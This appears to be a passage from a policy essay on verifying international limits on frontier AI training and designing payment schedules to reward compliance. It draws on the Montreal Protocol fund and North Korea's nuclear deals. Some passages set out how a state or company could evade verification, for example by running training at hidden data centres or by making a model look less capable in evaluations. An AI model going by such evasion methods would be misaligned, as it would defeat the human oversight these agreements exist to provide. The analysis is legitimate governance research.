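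Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has outlined what a US law might contain. According to Parekh's summary (2026) in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies whose models are among the most capable. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training such a model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

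Governments already have some control over AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. A payer should check what a country's existing law allows before paying for a new law.

Repealing a law takes time and usually attracts attention. A government can stop inspections more easily, so the verifier would have to review the office's work every year.

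### Declaring chips and data centres

The next possible milestone is a register listing each large data centre, its owner and its chips. Analysts often compare different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. A chip with 76% of an H100's performance counts as 0.76.

The baseline date matters far more than it did for refrigerants. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's capacity grew at that rate, setting the baseline six months later would raise it by about 80%. A government that expected limits would have a reason to buy chips before the baseline date, or to declare chips it did not have. The register would also need constant updating, because after a year the original entries would cover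 only about 30% of capacity.

A verifier could check a register of chips by following a random sample from the factory to the end of their use. If a country has declared 100,000 chips and 2,000 of them are somewhere else, inspecting 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. This works much better than sampling two foam factories out of 40, because the sample is larger and one missing chip is enough to prompt more questions. But sampling can't reveal chips that never entered the register. For those, the verifier needs the chipmakers' sales records, which are harder to obtain or trust if the chipmaker is in the country under inspection.

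Inspection could start before more advanced methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concluded that many ideal techniques were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Nuclear inspection offers some precedents, and Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares them with AI one mechanism at a time. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing nuclear inspectors' tamper-evident cameras and their practice of checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

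### What outsiders can learn about a data centre

Even if a government refuses inspectors, others can still observe its data centers from above. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a detailed example, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The data center is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

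Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of the units indicate how much power the computers inside can use. One of the site's three zones had so few cooling towers that they left it out of the estimate. The other two had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, which they estimated at 286 megawatts. Three of the four showed signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or blurred fan blades.

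The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start operating four months after they are sold. They concluded that about 105,000 chips of one type and 8,000 of an older type were operating, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

That is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times its capacity. But a modest cut would be too small to verify. If China promised to reduce Horinger's capacity by 20%, to about 65,000 H100-equivalents, the old and new figures would both fall well inside the range. The sales estimates would also become less reliable if Huawei had a reason to hide its sales.

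The images also cannot show what the chips are doing. Huawei's documents describe servers for both training models and running them, and the two would look much the same from above. Outside observation is therefore best for finding large sites that a country has left off its register, which inspectors can then ask to visit. A well-disguised site might escape notice, though building one would involve suppliers and workers who could report it.

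### Shutting down or removing capacity

Once a chip register exists, a country could promise to remove some of the chips on it. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the register and watch workers destroy the chips or take them away. This could take a few weeks. China's agreement to dismantle HCFC production lines worked on the same principle.

How long the cut lasts depends on what happens to the chips. An operator can restart chips that are only switched off, perhaps within hours. Chips in sealed storage are safer because an inspector can later see whether anyone broke the seal. Destroying chips is permanent, but the country can buy replacements, which will probably be faster.

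The milestone should therefore be based on how many chips the country still has rather than how many it has removed. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could destroy 20,000 as promised, install 60,000 new ones, and end up with 140,000. Companies also retire old chips routinely, so a payer who counted only removals might pay for ordinary replacement, much as China may have paid to close CFC plants that their owners already planned to shut.

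Removal is also expensive. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, replacing capacity equal to Horinger's would cost about $2.4 billion, more than half of everything the Multilateral Fund approved in its first 35 years. The country would also lose the capacity for every purpose, including medical research and customer service. A government worried only about the largest new models might get more for its money from a rule on training.

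### A limit on training runs

Such a rule might ban any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what its chips were used for last month. To be confident that nobody broke the limit, a verifier would need to know that companies described their declared runs accurately, that known data centres hosted no other large runs, and that there were no hidden data centres.

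Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would try to evade the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false description, an 80% chance of catching an undeclared run at a known site and a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater will use a hidden site. The chance of detection is then about 40%, however good the other checks are.

They describe six types of evidence, which the table groups into five. Each could in principle support all these checks.

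| Evidence | What was available in 2025 | What still needed work |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Limited records of what a chip ran; confidential computing on some chips | Features that can withstand attack by a government, and records that nobody can leave out |
| Devices that sample data passing between chips | Some versions could go onto existing hardware | Hardware that can capture all the traffic, and a way to match it to a declared task |
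| Power meters and other sensors | Simple sensors could go onto existing hardware | Working out from the readings how much computing took place |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable with little preparation | Evidence that they work when few people know about a violation |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Ways for other countries to check the findings |

Features built into chips could give verifiers the most complete view of how the chips are used. A chip could sign a record stating that it trained a certain model on certain data, without revealing the model or the data to the verifier. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, even in leading companies' products. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would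 cost $120 billion.

External devices avoid that cost but are less precise. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, or 9 million chip-days over 90 days, and its owner can account for 8.5 million. The other 500,000 chip-days equal about 5,600 chips running for the whole period, enough to complete more than half of the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> run in the earlier example. If the sensors are accurate only to within 6%, the verifier can't tell whether those chips were idle. To check a declared run, the verifier could repeat random parts of it on trusted computers and compare the results, but researchers still need better tests for forged records.

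People are the most practical source of evidence for now. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, which means many people might notice a violation. That advantage may shrink as AI does more of the work. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

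Opinions differ on how close AI verification is to working. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that rules on AI development can be verified and that the technology would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other. Baker and colleagues agree that states could eventually verify such rules, but expect the technical methods to be open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), says the paper examined several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. Pessimistic assumptions seem right where a government would lose money by admitting a violation.

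A training limit is also easy to abandon. A government can keep to it for years, then permit a larger run the day after it receives its last payment. A violation may be impossible to undo, because the model's owner can copy it. Late detection would therefore matter more for AI training than for most chemicals, where a country can at least stop adding to the damage.

### Why a fixed limit restrains less each year

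An ODP tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage in 2030 as in 2000, but 10<sup>26</sup> operations will train a better model in 2030 than in 2026 because developers keep finding ways to use computing more efficiently.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the price of getting answers from a model, which can fall because chips get cheaper, software runs models more efficiently, or a smaller model becomes good enough. How quickly a training limit weakens depends instead on how quickly developers reduce the operations needed to train a model of a given ability. Applying the 13-fold figure to a training limit would imply that it becomes about 2,200 times weaker in three years, which could be a large overestimate.

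The next table shows what a fixed limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would allow at three assumed rates of progress in training efficiency. Each entry is the number of operations a developer would have needed in the first year to train an equally capable model.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
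| 3-fold | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 4-fold | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

An agreement could lower the limit every year to compensate. At a 3-fold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after three years. A company would need to run about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 90 days to reach the original limit, but only 1,200 to reach the new one. Faster chips would reduce that number further. So a limit that at first applied to a few giant data centres would soon apply to many smaller ones, and the verifier would lose the advantage of watching a few producers instead of thousands of users.

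Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that governments can hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the newest models while others prepare defences. Governments could gain more time with rules on making and buying chips, but at a high cost. A training limit tied to payments would thus need an end date or regular review. Under a ten-year agreement with a fixed limit, the payments would buy less and less restraint, even if the country complied perfectly.

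Amodei's outline instead bases its thresholds on what a model can do. Under that plan, a company could not train or release a model above a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Such thresholds don't weaken as training becomes more efficient, but they are harder to agree on in advance than an operation count. A verifier also has to test the model, and a company has a reason to make it look less capable than it is.

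### A wait before building the next model

A fixed wait avoids the problem of efficiency because the length of a day doesn't change. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a legal speed limit, under which a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

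The wait would delay the next model by less than the wait itself, because researchers could still use the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work at twice their unaided speed and the new one at 2.5 times. In a 60-day wait they would do 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150, and could make up the difference in 12 days once they had the new model. A 14-day wait would delay them by less than three days. But if the new model made them ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay them by 48 days. The rule would slow companies most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow them.

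Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate and imagined that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would total 360 to 540 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder if countries later had to resume from a worse position.

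To verify the wait, the agreement would have to define when it starts, which is hard because companies can keep training a model after they start using it. It would also have to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, although the same experiment may do both. Anthropic currently makes these decisions about its own models. After the September essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race. An outside evaluator with access to the company's usage logs and staff could check whether anyone used the new model early. Sensors at a data centre would be less useful, because a few researchers using a model may need too little computing to be noticed.

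Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, so a wait can start now at a cooperating company, but the company can drop it at any time. Parekh reports that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A wait is much harder to verify between rival countries. Parekh also reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a single 90-day rule delayed the next model by 36 to 90 days, it could use up a tenth to a quarter of a 12-month lead. The US government would therefore want proof that Chinese companies were waiting too, but neither government is likely to give the other's evaluators unrestricted access to its best laboratories. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the laboratories' secrets, but those tools are not ready for a rule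 about how a handful of researchers use one model. Rivals could more easily begin with the register of chips, which reveals less about how their models work.

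## Drafting a payment schedule for AI restraint

The Multilateral Fund mostly pays for conversions, which firms have little reason to reverse, but AI restraint requires a country to give something up again every year. A company that skips a large training run in 2027 still has its chips, staff and data in 2028, when the same run would probably produce a better model. So a payer has to keep paying for as long as it wants the restraint, or replace the money with another incentive.

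### What recent proposals would offer

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would reward countries for verified limits on AI, usually with access to chips instead of cash. The "Secure Chips Agreement" that Belfield (2025) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closest to the Fund's method. Countries that supply advanced AI chips would sell large quantities only to countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards. A country found not to comply could not buy, but the suppliers could reassess it later.

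Future chip sales work somewhat like unpaid tranches, because advanced chips go out of date too quickly for a buyer to stockpile enough to do without later deliveries. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless their digital certificate is regularly renewed. Suppliers could then withdraw access they had already granted, whereas the Fund cannot recover money that a factory has properly spent.

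This leverage depends on a few US allies controlling the supply. Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger already runs on the company's own chips, so the threat is probably weaker against China than against countries that import all their chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Other countries could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused.

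The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a US-China deal called Plan A that does involve cash. Under the terms quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy. If the deal collapsed, each power would destroy its machines abroad before its rival could seize them. Each would therefore have valuable property at stake, much like a deposit. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a government might be tempted to seize such exposed sites or strike first, and that a false alarm could lead to their destruction.

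It is less clear who would pay whom than it was for refrigerants. The Fund's donors were richer than its recipients, but neither the United States nor China is an obvious donor to the other, and money may not make up for the strategic value either sees in AI. Payments seem more realistic for third countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, reports a suggestion that sharing AI technology could attract countries that are not at the frontier. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia hardly need cash, but they import many advanced chips.

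The schedules below adapt the Fund's rules to AI. The yearly limits, tranches, independent verification and unpaid balance come from the Fund, and the deposit resembles Plan A's foreign data centres. A "unit" could be a sum of money or a quantity of chips. The figures are invented, except that one schedule copies the proportions of China's first HCFC agreement.

### A hundred units over five years

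Suppose a payer promises a country 100 units over five years for staying below a limit on training runs. Secretly breaking the limit would be worth 20 units to the country. Verifiers have a 50% chance of catching the breach in time for the payer to withhold everything still unpaid. The country has a financial reason to comply only if half the unpaid balance is more than 20 units, so the balance has to stay above 40.

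| Payment | China's pattern: paid | Left | Late-weighted: paid | Left | With a deposit: paid | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 53 | 10 | 90 | 11 | 89 |
| 2 | 12 | 41 | 15 | 75 | 11 | 78 |
| 3 | 14 | 27 | 20 | 55 | 11 | 67 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 11 | 56 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 11 | 45 |

China's pattern stops deterring after the third payment, when the country has 27 units left to lose and cheating would cost it 13.5 on average. The late-weighted schedule stops deterring a year later, after the fourth payment, when 30 units are left and the expected loss is 15. The third schedule still deters after the fifth payment because the payer keeps 45 units as a deposit.

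These results depend heavily on the chance of detection. If it were 30%, the balance would have to exceed about 67 units. China's pattern would then fail after the first payment, the late-weighted schedule after the third, and the deposit schedule after the fourth.

Delaying payment should be easier for AI than it was for refrigerants. China's factories needed money early to buy equipment, but an AI company doesn't have to buy anything to skip a training run. It might still have debts to repay on its chips, so a payer may have to offer some money in the first year.

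### Deposits and yearly payments

A deposit gives verifiers more time. If the payer holds the 45 units until the end of the seventh year, it can still penalise the country for a secret run in the fifth year that verifiers discover two years later. It could pay the country interest in the meantime, about 2.25 units a year at 5%. But once the payer returns the deposit, the country can resume large training runs openly without losing anything.

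An open-ended yearly payment avoids this. Suppose the payer gives the country *p* units every year and stops for good if verifiers catch a violation. At a discount rate of 5%, the future payments are worth *p*/0.05, or 20*p*. Half of that exceeds the 20 units gained by cheating if *p* is more than 2.

That is too optimistic, because the country may not expect the payments to continue forever. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years, or about 6.7% a year. If the country thought the payments had the same yearly risk of ending, it would value them at about 8*p*, so the yearly payment would have to be about 5 units.

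At 5% interest, a fund of 100 units would earn almost exactly that. The payer could set aside the same sum as in the five-year agreement, pay out only the interest, keep the capital, and deter cheating for as long as the deal lasted. The country would probably prefer to have the 100 units, so it might demand a larger fund.

The payment may also have to grow, because a secret training run of a fixed size becomes more useful as training gets more efficient. If the value of such a run rose from 20 units to 40, the yearly payment would have to double. The payment must also be large enough that the country prefers staying in the agreement to leaving it openly. If the country loses 8 units a year by giving up large models, a payment of 5 will not keep it in, even though 5 would deter a country that wanted to stay from cheating secretly.

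Some restraint could be made more like a conversion, which would reduce the need for payments. Belfield describes limiting the bandwidth between chips so that they are hard to join into a cluster for training the most capable models. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests chips that can run only the model built into them. If a country replaced its general-purpose chips with these, it would have to buy new hardware before it could resume. The payer could fund the replacement once and then mainly check that no ordinary chips came in.

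Otherwise, the payments have to last until the restraint is no longer necessary. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposed restrictions are meant to be temporary, because broad restrictions also prevent people from getting the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits when, among other conditions, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems with controlling AI. They think this might take decades. A payment agreement could use such a condition instead of a fixed end date. The payer would then have to budget for payments of unknown duration, which the Fund's donors have never done, since they pledge money three years at a time.

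### North Korea's oil and reactors

Governments have already tried staged payments for military restraint. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze the reactors and related plants that could produce plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States would arrange for two new reactors less suited to that purpose, and for fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. North Korea would thus receive oil each year for maintaining the freeze, and the reactors as a much later reward.

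The United States moved first, but only with a written promise by Clinton (1994), in *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, to use the full powers of the presidency to arrange the financing. North Korea then stopped work at its declared sites. According to KEDO, the international consortium in charge of the new reactors, these sites included a small working reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed the freeze that November and stayed to monitor it.

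Under the *Agreed Framework*, oil deliveries had to begin within three months. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, gives the schedule as 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons annually after that. North Korea did not have to let inspectors account for all its nuclear material until later. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that the president needed Congress's help to carry out the American side, so the payer's promise was less certain than the letter might suggest.

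The freeze at the declared sites lasted eight years. But in October 2002, US officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea eventually admitted to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO suspended the oil in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors, and in January it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then the payers were also far behind schedule. The first of the two new reactors had been due in 2003 but was unlikely to run before 2008, and neither was ever built.

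North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Four months later, it reached a new agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea that provided much less aid at the start. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea would receive the equivalent of 50,000 tons of fuel oil for shutting down and sealing its main nuclear site at Yongbyon within 60 days, and up to 950,000 tons more for declaring all its nuclear programmes and disabling its facilities. The shutdown, which North Korea could easily reverse, therefore earned it only 5% of the total aid on offer.

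North Korea shut down the reactor in July 2007, about three months late. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* reports that the IAEA said its verification was going smoothly and that North Korea received the 50,000 tons. In October North Korea agreed to disable the reactor, the plutonium plant and a fuel factory, and four of the other governments promised a further 900,000 tons. Much of the disablement went ahead, but the talks failed in December 2008 because the governments could not agree on how to verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear work. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a second device in May.

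The 1994 agreement stopped the known reactor from making new plutonium for eight years. Its inspectors could check declared sites but could not tell whether there was a hidden programme, and an AI verifier would have the same problem with secret data centres. The 2007 schedule held back far more of the payment than China's HCFC agreement did, but the governments agreed on the amounts before agreeing on what evidence would release them. An AI agreement should define that evidence before the first payment.

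### Paying a government or a company

Paying a single AI company directly would have the same weakness as the Fund's early projects with single factories, though it may seem simpler because AI companies own most of the relevant chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. If it pauses alone, it could lose years of work while the others carry on.

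Paying the government therefore makes more sense, because it can bind every company in the country. The government could pass money on through contracts and hold part of it back until each company had complied, as China did with chemical producers. The limit would also have to cover training that the country's companies do on rented chips abroad. Otherwise they could move their largest runs abroad and the government could still collect the payment. Direct payments to companies would suit one-off tasks, such as destroying registered chips while inspectors watch.

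### Who releases the money

In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. If both had to agree before such a council released money, the payer could block a payment the recipient had earned. If both had to agree before it withheld money, a recipient that violated the agreement could block that decision. Under the Fund's consensus rule, other governments can at least press a member that is being unreasonable, but a council of two rivals has no other members to do this.

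The payer could put each year's money in a bank in a third country. A technical panel, with members chosen by both sides and a chair acceptable to both, would decide by a fixed date whether the recipient had met its limit, and the bank would have to follow the panel's decision. The recipient would know that the money existed, and neither government could block a payment because relations had worsened for some other reason. Finding a chair whom both governments trust might take a long time.

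The two governments would also need offices to deal with the panel. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has many interested agencies but none clearly empowered to evaluate risks from the most capable models. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has a related weakness, because it explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing but includes no real procedures for making decisions.

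### Partial payments

For supporting tasks, the payer could use the European Union's method of deducting a set amount for each one missed. Of an 11-unit payment, 8 units might depend on the training limit and 1 each on updating the chip register, staffing the licensing office and completing inspections on time. A country that missed only the register deadline would still receive 10 units.

The training limit needs a different rule, because a single run over the limit can produce the whole benefit of cheating. The Fund can charge for each excess kilogram because each one does a similar amount of damage. The AI agreement could allow a small margin for honest mistakes, perhaps 5% above the limit, and treat anything larger as a full violation that puts the entire unpaid balance at risk.

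Refusing an inspection should carry the same penalty as breaking the limit. If the penalty for refusing were only one or two units, a country that had broken the limit would refuse the inspection and take the smaller penalty.

### When the evidence is disputed

Suppose verifiers raise an alarm in half of the years when a country cheats, but also in 5% of the years when it doesn't. If the country cheats in one year out of ten, then 100 years will produce, on average, 5 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, so nearly half the alarms will be wrong.

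Cancelling the money after every alarm would therefore often punish an honest country. It would also weaken the incentive to comply, because cheating would raise the chance of losing the balance by only 45 percentage points, from 5% to 50%. In the earlier example, the balance would have to stay above 44 units instead of 40. Under China's payment pattern, it would fall below that level after the second payment, when 41 units are left.

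Suspending the payment first would be better. The money would stay in the third-country bank while inspectors visited the site and the company opened its records. The panel would have a deadline, perhaps 60 days. If the evidence was still unclear by then, the panel could release part of the payment and keep the rest until the next verification. An intelligence agency might refuse to show the panel how it learned of a suspected run. Its tip could be enough to start an inspection, but the panel should not cancel a payment on evidence its members cannot examine.

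Inspectors should also stay in the country throughout a dispute. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, other governments could no longer monitor even the declared sites. An AI agreement could cancel the whole deposit if the country expels inspectors. That would give an angry government a reason to wait, though it wouldn't stop one that had already decided to leave.

### One secret run could be enough

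A country might gain far more than 20 units from a secret run. If the gain were 200 and the chance of detection 50%, the unpaid balance would have to exceed 400 to deter the run. That is four times the value of the whole agreement, so no rearrangement of the tranches would be enough.

The reply is that the country would also have to fear its rival's response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries pause their most advanced AI work. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, both resume and they race. In the paper's example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and a race is worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

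The model does not include payments, but they are easy to add. If each country received an extra 0.5 as long as nobody caught it cheating, the necessary chance of detection would fall to 0.7/2.7, or about 26%. So a payment can help even when it is much smaller than the gain from winning a race.

However, with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would pay for in the example. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and a government that valued winning more would need a stronger deterrent.

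A payer could also make secret runs harder by paying for chips to be declared and inspected. In a podcast episode on Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report its authors' view that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Equipment to check these centres might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force a response.

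### Verification may come too late

The Fund's yearly verification may be too slow for AI. Companies can keep adding chips during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it will progress. Gan estimates how long a country that is six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

| Months since the pause began | Months needed to catch up | Is the agreement still worth its monitoring cost? |
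|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

If the follower resumed a year into the pause and the leader found out ten months later, the follower would have overtaken it by then. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, the two countries need more and more monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months in this example, the monitoring costs each of them more than the agreement is worth. If the leader also needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only about 11 months.

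Tranches would therefore have to follow much shorter periods, perhaps three months at first and then one month. Most of the evidence would come from sensors and resident inspectors. The deposit would cover violations discovered afterwards, although withholding it cannot undo a training run.

Outside money might do more good here if it paid for monitoring. In Gan's model, halving each country's monitoring costs extends the agreement from 19 months to almost 32, while doubling them prevents any agreement. A fund that covered half of both countries' costs would have the same effect as cheaper technology. A verified commitment to do equal amounts of safety research also extends the agreement, to about 25 months, because it makes the pause more valuable to both sides.

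### Paying countries that threaten to build

If governments pay to stop dangerous projects, other governments may start such projects to be paid. North Korea was offered reactors after a confrontation over a suspected weapons programme. A country that had never started one would not have received that offer.

The Fund does not pay for HFC factories built after a cut-off date. An AI agreement could likewise refuse to pay for data centres built after a date in the past, so that governments could not build new ones to qualify. The largest payments would still go to the countries that had built the most before that date.

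It would be better to give similar benefits to every country that accepts the limits and inspections, including those with no large data centres, because a government would then gain little by threatening to build them. The benefits might be chips for permitted uses. A country that already had a large AI industry would be giving up more, though, and could reasonably ask for more. Offering benefits to every country would also cost much more than paying a few.

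### Where governments stand

The main international initiative at the end of 2026 has no payment terms. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four parts. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve useful purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

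The announcement sets no limit on training runs and no consequences for a country that breaks the agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help, which could one day become a reward for accepting inspections. The government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

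*The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina that September, instead stresses productivity and economic growth. The United States had already rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, as the Deccan Herald noted when the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact at the 2025 summit. It would probably also object to an international fund with the power to judge US companies, but this need not rule out a direct agreement with China.

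The US and Chinese governments have at least had reason to discuss one. By September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), researchers in the United States, China and the UK, argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

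Some companies have also asked for a common system. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. Independent checking of developers is the part of Burnham's plan that matters most for future payments. If governments agreed to it, outside experts could begin examining companies' work before anyone settled on a limit or a price.
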